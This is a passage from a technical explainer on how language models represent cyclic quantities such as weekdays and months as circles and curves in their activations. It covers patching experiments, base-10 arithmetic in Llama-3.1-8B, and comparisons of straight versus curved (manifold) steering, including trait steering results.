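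Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the theory on the months, using a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variance in the table. The predicted and learned coordinates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. They also extended the theory to other symmetries, which give interleaved circles for the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales and spherical patterns for the stars.

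Even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. This is because other words also provide information about the season. For example, "ski" appears with December more than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes inside large language models.

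A shortage of dimensions also contributes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress lists of which words appeared in a passage. When dimensions were scarce, the months formed a circle near related words, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". With more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

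Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding, because each month has its own detector and the circle only reflects which detectors tend to be active together. They contrast these with value-coding features, from which a number such as the cosine of an angle can be read linearly. Networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) form circles even though no two numbers appear together more than any others, because the task calls for sines and cosines. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of number representations, similarly reports that splitting long numbers into several tokens forces a model to add modulo 1,000, which produces circles.

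A circle can therefore appear in a plot even if the model never uses it to calculate anything. Only an intervention can show whether the model does.

### Seven days on a circle

Some arithmetic shows what a steering vector can and can't do here. Place the days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday as k = 0 and Sunday as k = 6:

x_k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Suppose an experimenter wants a vector for "one day later". The usual recipe pairs each day with the next and averages the differences. But the differences form a closed loop:

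(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x₀ − x₆) = 0.

Every term cancels, so the steering vector is exactly zero even though the order of the days is perfectly encoded. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the steps around any closed loop sum to zero, whatever its shape. On an open curve, such as the one for historical years, the steps add up to the last point minus the first, so "later" does have an average direction.

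With real activations, the average would not be exactly zero, because noise and quirks of the prompts would leave a small remainder. If the experimenter then scaled this remainder up to a standard length, it would push the model strongly in a more or less arbitrary direction.

Using only one pair of days doesn't solve the problem. The vector x₁ − x₀ takes Monday to Tuesday, and it moves Tuesday nearest to Wednesday and Sunday nearest to Monday. But it leaves Wednesday and Thursday nearest to where they started, and it moves Friday nearest to Thursday and Saturday nearest to Friday, because on the far side of the circle it points toward earlier days.

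Now suppose the experimenter wants to steer towards one particular day, x_T. The mean with the concept is x_T. The seven positions sum to zero, so the mean of the other six is −x_T/6. The difference of means is

v = x_T − (−x_T/6) = (7/6)x_T.

This vector has length 7/6 and points at the target. The table gives each day's position after adding αv, with angles measured from the target. A point is closer to the target than to any other day if its angle is below 25.7°.

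| Starting day | Start | α = 1: angle | α = 1: distance from centre | α = 1: nearest day | α = 2: angle | α = 2: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0° | 0° | 2.17 | target | 0° | 3.33 |
| One day away | 51.4° | 23.6° | 1.95 | target | 14.8° | 3.06 |
| Two days away | 102.9° | 45.9° | 1.36 | neighbour of target | 24.8° | 2.33 |
| Three days away | 154.3° | 58.5° | 0.51 | neighbour of target | 16.9° | 1.50 |

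At α = 1, only the days on either side of the target reach it. Days two or three steps away end up nearest to one of the target's neighbours, so scoring only exact hits would count four of the six other days as failures. Every day reaches the target's sector once α passes about 1.93. But by α = 2, the neighbouring days are about three radii from the centre, well outside the range the model normally produces. If later layers respond badly to activations that large, the experimenter may find no strength that works for every starting day.

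If a model represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle, adding a fixed vector can steer it toward "Tuesday", but no fixed vector can steer it from every day to the next, because each day has to move in a different direction. Steering toward "tomorrow" would therefore fail even if the circle lay cleanly in a plane, so that failure isn't evidence that the model ignores the order of the days or encodes them nonlinearly. If steering toward "Tuesday" failed across a wide range of strengths, that would be evidence against the model using such a circle at the site where the vector was added.

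## Does a model compute with the circles found in its activations?

A model that places the days of the week on a circle could use the circle to work out which day comes five days after Thursday. It would rotate the point for Thursday by five-sevenths of a full turn and arrive at Tuesday, with no extra step needed to pass from Sunday to Monday. Llama-3.1-8B has such circles but answers calendar questions by ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February.

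Researchers had good reason to expect rotation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network, trained only on modular addition, that represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. If θ_a and θ_b are the angles for a and b, the position of the sum follows from

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and the matching formula for the sine. On a circle with twelve positions, January follows December automatically.

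### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues looked for causal evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B compute with these circles. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day and intervals of one to seven days, for a total of 49 problems. The same design with months gave 144 problems. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

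They then changed the starting day inside the model.

1. Collect the activations at the token for the starting day and keep their first five principal components. Call this projection W.
2. Fit a linear map P from those five numbers to circle(k), the position of day k when the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Engels and colleagues call this a circular probe.
3. To change the day to k′, replace the activation with

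x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(k′) − PWx̄),

where x̄ is the mean activation over all prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a point on the circle back into the five components.

The new activation is average except for its position on the circle. Engels and colleagues averaged out the other directions because they might still encode the old day, and later layers could use that information.

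They tried each problem with every other possible starting day or month and measured how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one. In early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as patching in the whole activation from a prompt with the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

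Fitting a probe to a circle could in principle create the circle it is meant to find. To check for this, Engels and colleagues repeated the test at layer 8 of Mistral in the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found without using the order of the days. The new answer's logit was on average 2.01 higher than the old one's, compared with 2.58 higher for the fitted probe.

They also placed the activation at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2, including positions the model would never produce. The results suggest that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. Gupta and colleagues found a possible role for the radius in Llama-3.1-8B. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the direction of one of the two days but moved towards the centre as the prompt made the day less certain. When the prompt gave both days equal weight,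 the radius was 21–27% smaller than when it clearly indicated one day.

These interventions are good evidence that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that those layers find the answer by rotation. A model could use the angle only to identify which of the seven days it is, then look up the answer in a table. Moving the point would still change the answer, and the sweep would still produce a wedge for each day.

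### Learning which subspace to patch

To find out what happens after the model has read the day, researchers have to examine a later stage of the computation, where they may not know what to look for. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common tool for this, distributed alignment search. The researcher proposes a variable, such as the starting month, and the method learns which subspace to patch to change it.

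Geiger and colleagues explain the need for this with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network rotates them by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ stores p. When p is false and q is true, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Patching in h₁ from a run where both are true changes it to 0.60, which should change the output to "true" if the hypothesis is right. But the sum is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the activation back by 20°, one coordinate equals x₁ exactly, and patching that coordinate works every time. Without the rotation, they might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store p separately.

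In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so the method finds it by gradient descent. Let o be the original prompt, c a second prompt, and R a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length 1. The patch is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

This is the subspace patch from the first section with P = RRᵀ, except that training chooses the subspace. The language model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts R to minimise the cross-entropy between the model's output after the patch and the answer that the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

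The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the patched model gives the predicted answer on pairs of prompts held out from training. For example, if R has captured the starting month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

A high score can still mislead about what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that appeared to store, with perfect accuracy, whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that it held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the entailment. Similarly, a subspace that controls the answer "February" might contain February itself or the number 14, from which later layers could compute February.

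### Six plus August is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks: months, weekdays, hours on the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". They trained separate subspaces for the starting value, the interval and the answer, all at the last token of the prompt. They used only questions the model answered correctly.

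In all four tasks, the decisive step happens in the layer 18 MLP. Patching before this MLP can change the starting value or the interval separately in the calendar and clock tasks. Accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points after the MLP, where patching can change the answer instead.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Interval, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
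|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The subspaces for months and weekdays had eight dimensions, and most of the others had sixteen. The two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate, but the answer appeared at the same place.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circles with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. At the token for the starting day or month, they found the circle throughout the network. At the last token, where the model combines the starting value and the interval, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. If the model computed the answer by rotation, that circle should have appeared by layer 18.

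The missing circle is only weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the probe searched only the first five principal components, where larger sources of variation can hide a circle. Engels and colleagues also saw no obvious circle for the answer in Mistral's leading components, but a clear one appeared at layer 25 after they subtracted what a regression could predict from the starting day and the interval separately.

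Patching between tasks gives much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the answer subspace from "6+8=" and patched it into questions about months. If layer 18 represents a number that later layers convert into a month, the model should answer "February" whatever the original question was. Patching produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar and clock tasks.

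They also patched from month questions into plain sums. After a patch from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8). It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month. Month questions whose numbers add up to 3 or 15 all have the answer March, but the two sums produced different numbers after patching. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so a patch that transferred only a position on that circle would have produced the same number for both.

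The activations also contained the right sum for some questions that the model answered wrong. For example, October plus twenty months is 10 + 20 = 30, which corresponds to June. When the model got a month question wrong, patching its activations into a plain addition problem still produced the correct total in 63% of cases, so many of these errors seem to arise when the model converts the sum into a month.

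The model's mistakes also fit this account, though less decisively. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. Rotation would make both kinds of question equally easy. This pattern may depend on the prompt or the model version, because Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month problems in Engels and colleagues' experiment, even though 78 had sums above 12.

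The evidence for weekdays is weaker than the evidence for months, because Feucht and colleagues chose how to number the days after seeing the results. When they patched activations from weekday questions into plain sums, the answers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later steering experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering, and acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers them.

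### Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10

The addition itself uses circles, but they belong to numbers rather than to months. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of

[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …],

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily, while each pair of later entries goes round a circle once every T numbers, so the whole shape is a kind of helix. Researchers call the sine and cosine terms Fourier features. Period 2 distinguishes odd from even, and period 10 gives the last digit.

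Short periods keep neighbouring numbers apart. On a circle with a period of 100, 14 and 15 are 3.6° apart. They are 36° apart when the period is 10, and on opposite sides when it is 2. Long periods are still necessary because 4, 14 and 24 all fall on the same point when the period is 10.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read these features from plain sums. For each period T, one probe predicted sin(2πn/T) and the other cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Applied to the calendar questions, they revealed circles with the same base-10 periods. (This may also explain the extra 100 in some patched answers, since 14 and 114 sit at the same angle on all six circles.)

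Unlike the period of 2, the periods of 5 and 10 are incompatible with a calendar circle, because a pattern that repeats every twelve months can only be built from waves with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months.

To test whether the model uses these features, Feucht and colleagues steered them towards a new sum n′. For each period, they measured the current probe readings ŝ and ĉ and the radius r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²), and then set

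h̃ = h + (αr sin(2πn′/T) − ŝ)w_sin + (αr cos(2πn′/T) − ĉ)w_cos,

where w_sin and w_cos are the probe directions scaled to length 1. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the amount added depends on the activation's current position. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

Averaged over all prompts, the model's answers followed the target in every task, even though the probes had been trained only on plain sums. But this required α = 10, which put the steered points ten times as far from the centre as the model's own. Results also varied by prompt. For example, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

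General damage would not produce the right month for so many different targets, so the features do affect the answer. The tenfold scaling makes it harder to say how much they normally contribute. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the scaling is needed because the features at layer 18 don't fully override what happens later. It may also be needed because directions chosen for reading a value are not necessarily the best for changing it, as Park and colleagues showed for the final layer.

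In a further test that didn't need oversized activations, Feucht and colleagues searched the layer 18 MLP for neurons that write mainly into the answer subspace for plain sums, and found 28, about 0.2% of the total. When they set these neurons to zero, accuracy fell from 95% to 24% on plain sums, and from 81% to 37% on month questions with intervals of up to twelve. When they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was 86% on plain sums and 78% on months.

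The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group responds with one of the six periods and writes to the circle with that period. In the hours task, 17 of the neurons read mainly the starting hour through one set of weights and mainly the interval through another, and multiply the two readings. Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd from even numbers. Without these two, probability shifts from the correct answer to its neighbours.

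### How far the two studies conflict

Most of the results are compatible, because the studies tested different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token for the starting day, mainly in early layers. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18, after the model had copied the day there. A model could read "August" from a circle, convert it to 8, do the sum in base 10 and convert the result back into a month. Moving the point on the circle would then change the answer, even though the model did not do the addition by rotating around the circle.

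The circle that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 also fits this sequence, since Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the answer in late layers too. The two groups disagree about what the late circle means. Engels and colleagues suggested that their models might calculate the answer with trigonometry on the calendar circle, as small networks do, but in Llama-3.1-8B the sum exists before that circle appears.

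Nobody has yet shown that Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B adds in base 10. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, so it could still use the calendar circle for that step.

### A curve that a model does use

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with the curved character count that Gurnee and colleagues found in its activations. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. Its activations represent the number of characters so far on the line at the current token, and the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens. Both quantities lie on curves, and certain attention heads compare them.

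How strongly an attention head attends from one token to an earlier one depends on the dot product of their activations after learned matrices transform them. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices twist the curve for the character count so that each count i lines up with a slightly larger line width, i + ε. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when about ε characters remain on the line.

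In a simplified version with both quantities on a circle, count i would sit at angle ci and width w at angle cw, for some constant c. If the head turns the count by cε, the dot product is

cos(c(i + ε − w)),

which peaks when w − i = ε. If each quantity were a single number along one direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product i·w keeps growing as the line gets longer, with no peak near the end. So the extra dimensions do something that one direction could not.

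One head isn't precise enough, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads with different offsets together trace a two-dimensional curve that separates these values well. Later in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

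Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening. When they set the subspace for the character count to zero, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The substitution mentioned in the last section, which moved the line break, started at a point where the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". They replaced the activation a with

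a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the mean activation for a count of c. They made the change in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, so the result doesn't show that a change at one site would be enough.

Like ordinary steering, this substitution adds a difference of means, but the vector μ_c − μ₄₂ depends on both the current count and the target.

They also tried changing the model's input instead of its activations. The string "@@" marks positions in listings of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it as if it were a line break. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, with the line length unchanged, drew the heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a much smaller effect.

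This evidence goes further than that from calendar circles because Gurnee and colleagues identified the heads that transform the curve. In the calendar case, moving a point changed the answer, but nobody found a component that rotates the point by the requested number of days.

### When steering on a visible circle fails

A circle in a plot of activations is thus a poor guide to where steering will work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weekday circle remains visible at the token for the starting day throughout the network, but Feucht and colleagues found that patching that token's whole activation has no effect on the answer after about layer 17. By then the model has already copied the relevant information to the last token. Steering the circle at that token in layer 20 would therefore have no effect, however closely the intervention followed the curve.

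Steering can also fail because the circle doesn't represent the quantity the experimenter wants to change. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the space between neighbouring days on the weekday circle represents the hours between them, since a day's position shifts slightly with the time of day. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for the day along a fitted curve, up to halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The hour could be steered along a different direction, which runs from early times to late ones and lies outside the plane of the weekday circle. A push of the same size towards late times made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite push made it 1.8 hours earlier.

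In other cases, a model has a circle but cannot do the task. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, but it solved only 8 of Engels and colleagues' 49 weekday problems and 10 of their 144 month problems, about as many as expected from guessing. Failing to steer its answers to these problems would therefore not be evidence about the form of the encoding.

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models an order for familiar items that conflicted with the usual one. In the larger models, the activations followed the new order. Patching one item's activation in place of another's made the model name the next item in the new order, not the usual one. A circle measured on ordinary text may therefore be the wrong one to steer when the prompt sets a different order.

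None of these failures requires a nonlinear encoding. In the month task, an eight-dimensional linear subspace was enough to change the answer, and each of the base-10 circles lies in a plane. An experimenter intervening on the calendar circle would have chosen the wrong variable. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem early in their project, when patching and probing made little progress. They were using one-dimensional probes to look for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

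An experimenter who suspects this problem can first patch the whole activation to check that the site affects the answer. If it does, they can then look for inputs on which the competing hypotheses predict different results. With calendar months, sums of 3 and 15 served this purpose because they give the same month but are different numbers. A pair such as Monday and Tuesday would not have helped, because the two days have different positions both on a calendar circle and in a list of numbers.

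## Does steering along a curve succeed where a straight line fails?

Steering along a curve can work better than steering in a straight line, but in the clearest experiments both reach the target and differ in the answers the model gives on the way. When researchers moved Llama-3.1-8B's answer from Monday to Thursday along a curve through the days, it passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight paths, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of these paths, words that aren't days sometimes had more total probability than any single day.

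### Fitting the curves

Wurgaft and colleagues call their method manifold steering. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They worked at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the model answers.

1. Run the model on every question in a task (49 for weekdays, 909 for ages) and reduce each activation to its first 64 principal components.
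2. Average the activations of all questions that have the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. Each average is a centroid.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, that passes exactly through the centroids in order. For days and months, the curve closes on itself.

They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to all the possible answers, with one extra entry for every other token. They measured how far apart two such distributions p and q are by the Hellinger distance,

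d_H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company's summary of the work for a wider audience, explains why the weekday outputs also form a rough circle. When the model answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday more of the remaining probability than Thursday.

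Before steering, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether distances between activations match distances along the behaviour curve. They measured the activation distances first along the fitted curve and then in a straight line.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

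The two values of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they appear. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order of the points, and distance along any curve grows with every step. Two curves through the same ordered list will therefore have closely matching distances if their steps are fairly even. The low straight-line figures are more informative, because they suggest that the activation curve bends so much that values far apart in the sequence can lie close together in space.

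### Two routes to the same day

Let c_a and c_b be the centroids for the starting answer and the target, u_a and u_b their positions along the curve, and s the function that turns a position into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two routes are

straight: (1 − t)c_a + t·c_b,
curved: s((1 − t)u_a + t·u_b).

Both routes start at c_a and end at c_b. Each point on the straight route is a weighted average of two activations. Each point on the curved route is found by taking a weighted average of two positions and looking up the activation at that point on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each route, substituted each one for the model's own activation, and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 questions.

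Even the straight route is more flexible than ordinary steering, because the vector c_b − c_a depends on the starting day as well as the target. Reaching the right answer this way doesn't mean that one fixed vector would work from every starting day.

On an idealised circle of seven evenly spaced days, a straight path from Monday to Thursday causes trouble midway because it passes near the centre, where no day stands out. Its midpoint is 0.22 radii from the centre, and its distance from the seven days ranges from 0.81 to 1.22 radii. The halfway point along the circle is 0.45 radii from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 radii from Saturday.

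The researchers scored each route by how far the model's outputs strayed from the behaviour curve. At each point, they measured the distance −log Σ √pᵢ√qᵢ between the model's output p and the nearest distribution q on the curve, then accumulated these distances over the route. For weekdays, the curved route scored 0.34 and the straight route 0.93. The scores were 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average, the straight route strayed 2.8 times as far.

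Curved steering replaced only the 64 principal components of the activation, whereas straight steering replaced all of it. This difference probably matters little. There are 49 weekday questions and 48 letter questions, so each set can vary in at most 48 dimensions, and 64 components capture all the variation between its questions. The curve's advantage was about as large in those two tasks as in the others.

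A more serious problem is that the behaviour curve is partly a guess. For weekdays, it passes through seven average outputs, and the spline interpolates between them. An output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday therefore scores as natural even if the model never gives such an answer without steering.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and started with a straight line in activation space. They then used an optimiser to bend the line until the model's outputs followed the chosen path. The line moved towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variance in the optimised path, compared with 42% for a straight line. The gap was larger for months (75% and 32%) and letters (78% and 23%), and smaller for ages (47% and 24%). In three of the tasks, a small penalty on unusual activation lengths may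 have discouraged shortcuts through the middle. The weekday run had no such penalty, so the penalty can't explain its result.

The method also works beyond calendars and lists. In one experiment, the researchers assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along the sheet moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement. Straight steering again produced jumps.

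Another experiment used a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line made it appear blurred or in an ambiguous place before it jumped to its destination.

In every language task, the concept being steered is also the answer the model gives. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested concepts such as refusal or flattery, which affect behaviour less directly and have no obvious order for a curve to follow.

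### Changing a mean without changing the spread

The advantage of a curve is easier to interpret when the quantity has real intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers could therefore read the model's inferred mean and standard deviation from its output. They describe these inferred values as the model's belief about where the numbers come from.

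Lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 produced activations along a curve. Lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 produced a second curve. Sarfati and colleagues call these curves belief manifolds.

They then tried to raise the inferred mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The ordinary steering vector is the average activation for a mean of 700 minus the average activation for a mean of 300. Adding half of this vector at the last layer brought the mean to 500 but made the distribution much wider. Steering along a spline through the activations for the intermediate means also brought the mean to 500 but kept the standard deviation close to 100, a difference that measuring only the mean would have missed.

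Curvature alone doesn't explain why the distribution widened. Park and colleagues' formula makes log-probabilities linear in the final activation, up to a constant. If the model's outputs were exactly normal, the halfway point would average two parabolas:

½[(y − 300)² + (y − 700)²] = (y − 500)² + 40,000.

The constant disappears when the probabilities are normalised, which leaves a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original spread. In this ideal case, the straight path would have worked perfectly. Something else must have widened the actual distribution, perhaps the rescaling the model applies before its final step, or output probabilities that fall off more slowly than a normal distribution's.

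The model can produce a wide distribution of predictions without steering when the evidence changes, so a wide distribution isn't necessarily a sign of an unnatural state. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers centred on 300 and then switched to numbers centred on 700. The mean of its predictions moved quickly to the new value, but the distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

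Linear probes could identify the mean from the activations with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe that separated two neighbouring means did worse on pairs further away, because the relevant direction turns along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 widened the distribution, as the ordinary steering vector had. Turning the probe direction gradually kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. The experiments used only lists of numbers, and similar continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

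### Behavioural traits and personas

Most steering research concerns traits with no known order. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested steering along a curve on eight such traits, including power-seeking, humour and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown).

They began by testing whether activation space is flat. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them, and then computed

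R = d_geo / d_Euc

for 500 pairs of activations per concept. Here d_geo is the length of the shortest path between two codes, measured mainly by how far the reconstructed activation moves along the way, and d_Euc is the straight-line distance between the codes. They found many pairs with R well above 1 and concluded that the space is curved.

This doesn't follow, because the two distances are in different units. If the autoencoder multiplied each code by three to reconstruct the activation, R would be 3 for every pair even in a flat space. If it stretched some axes more than others, R would also vary from pair to pair.

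The steering method itself doesn't depend on this ratio.

1. Collect activations with and without the trait.
2. Apply kernel principal component analysis with the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p, where p is 2 or 3. This amounts to ordinary principal component analysis on products of up to p coordinates. Keep 20 components.
3. Compute the difference of means in this new space, and add a multiple of it to the current activation's position there.
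4. Convert the result back into an activation by an approximate inverse. Add back whatever part of the original activation the 20 components had missed.

The step in the new space is the same for every input, but the corresponding step in activation space varies in direction and length. With p = 1, the method reduces to linear steering.

Raval and colleagues compared it with a difference-of-means vector on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four give the rise in a score out of 100 that another language model assigned to longer responses.

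| Trait | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi, straight | Phi, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

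The curved method did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight with longer responses. The claim in the paper's abstract that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong.

The most striking result is for corrigibility in Phi, where straight steering had almost no effect and the curved method raised the probability by 93 points. But straight steering barely moved any of Phi's multiple-choice answers, although it worked well on its longer responses, so the vectors for the multiple-choice questions may have been poor. Azizi and colleagues made failing vectors effective by removing a small component, without using a curve. It would be fairer to compare the curved method with a vector repaired in this way.

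The gains may also come from adapting the steering to the input. When Raval and colleagues clustered Llama's activations for corrigibility, the best straight direction differed considerably from cluster to cluster. Using a separate straight vector for each cluster would also adapt the steering to the input. If that worked as well as following a curve, curvature would not be the reason for the improvement.

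Their simulation supports a role for curvature under controlled conditions. They placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes and steered from one group to the other. On large, nearly flat spheres, straight and curved steering did about equally well. On small ones, straight steering pushed points much further from the surface.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, steered between personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician or a character from a novel. They recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models of 7–8 billion parameters and linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. They found the shortest route between two personas through these links and smoothed it with a spline. They generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each of ten points along the smoothed route.

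The curved route helped most for pairs of personas where it differed most from the straight one. For those pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, the curved route made the responses at each point more consistent (0.72 against 0.58 on a similarity scale), and personality scores moved in the intended direction at 69% of steps, compared with 52% for the straight route. Where the two routes nearly coincided, the methods performed about equally. Three human raters gave the curved method 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight method 3.41.

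Xu and colleagues also tried the route without smoothing, following the links from one recorded persona to the next. This comparison separates the benefit of a smooth curve from the benefit of staying near real activations. In Llama, the unsmoothed route raised consistency from 0.58 to 0.67, almost two-thirds of the smooth curve's improvement. In Mistral, it did as well as the smooth curve. Smoothing mattered more for steady progress, since without it personality scores in Llama moved the right way at only 58% of steps.

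*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes straight and curved steering as shortest paths under different definitions of distance. With ordinary distance, the shortest path is a straight line. If distance is defined to be longer through regions with few natural activations, the shortest path bends around them. The paper's method learns this second kind of distance without labelled centroids or a known order. It reliably reached the target answer in all four arithmetic tasks, but its intermediate outputs were more natural than those of other methods only in tasks with fewer possible answers.

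### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues questioned whether the points between two days on the weekday curve mean anything to the model. They used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues but steered at layer 2, on the day's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If a is the original activation and c_d the centroid for the day in the sentence, the steered activation is

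a + s(u) − c_d.

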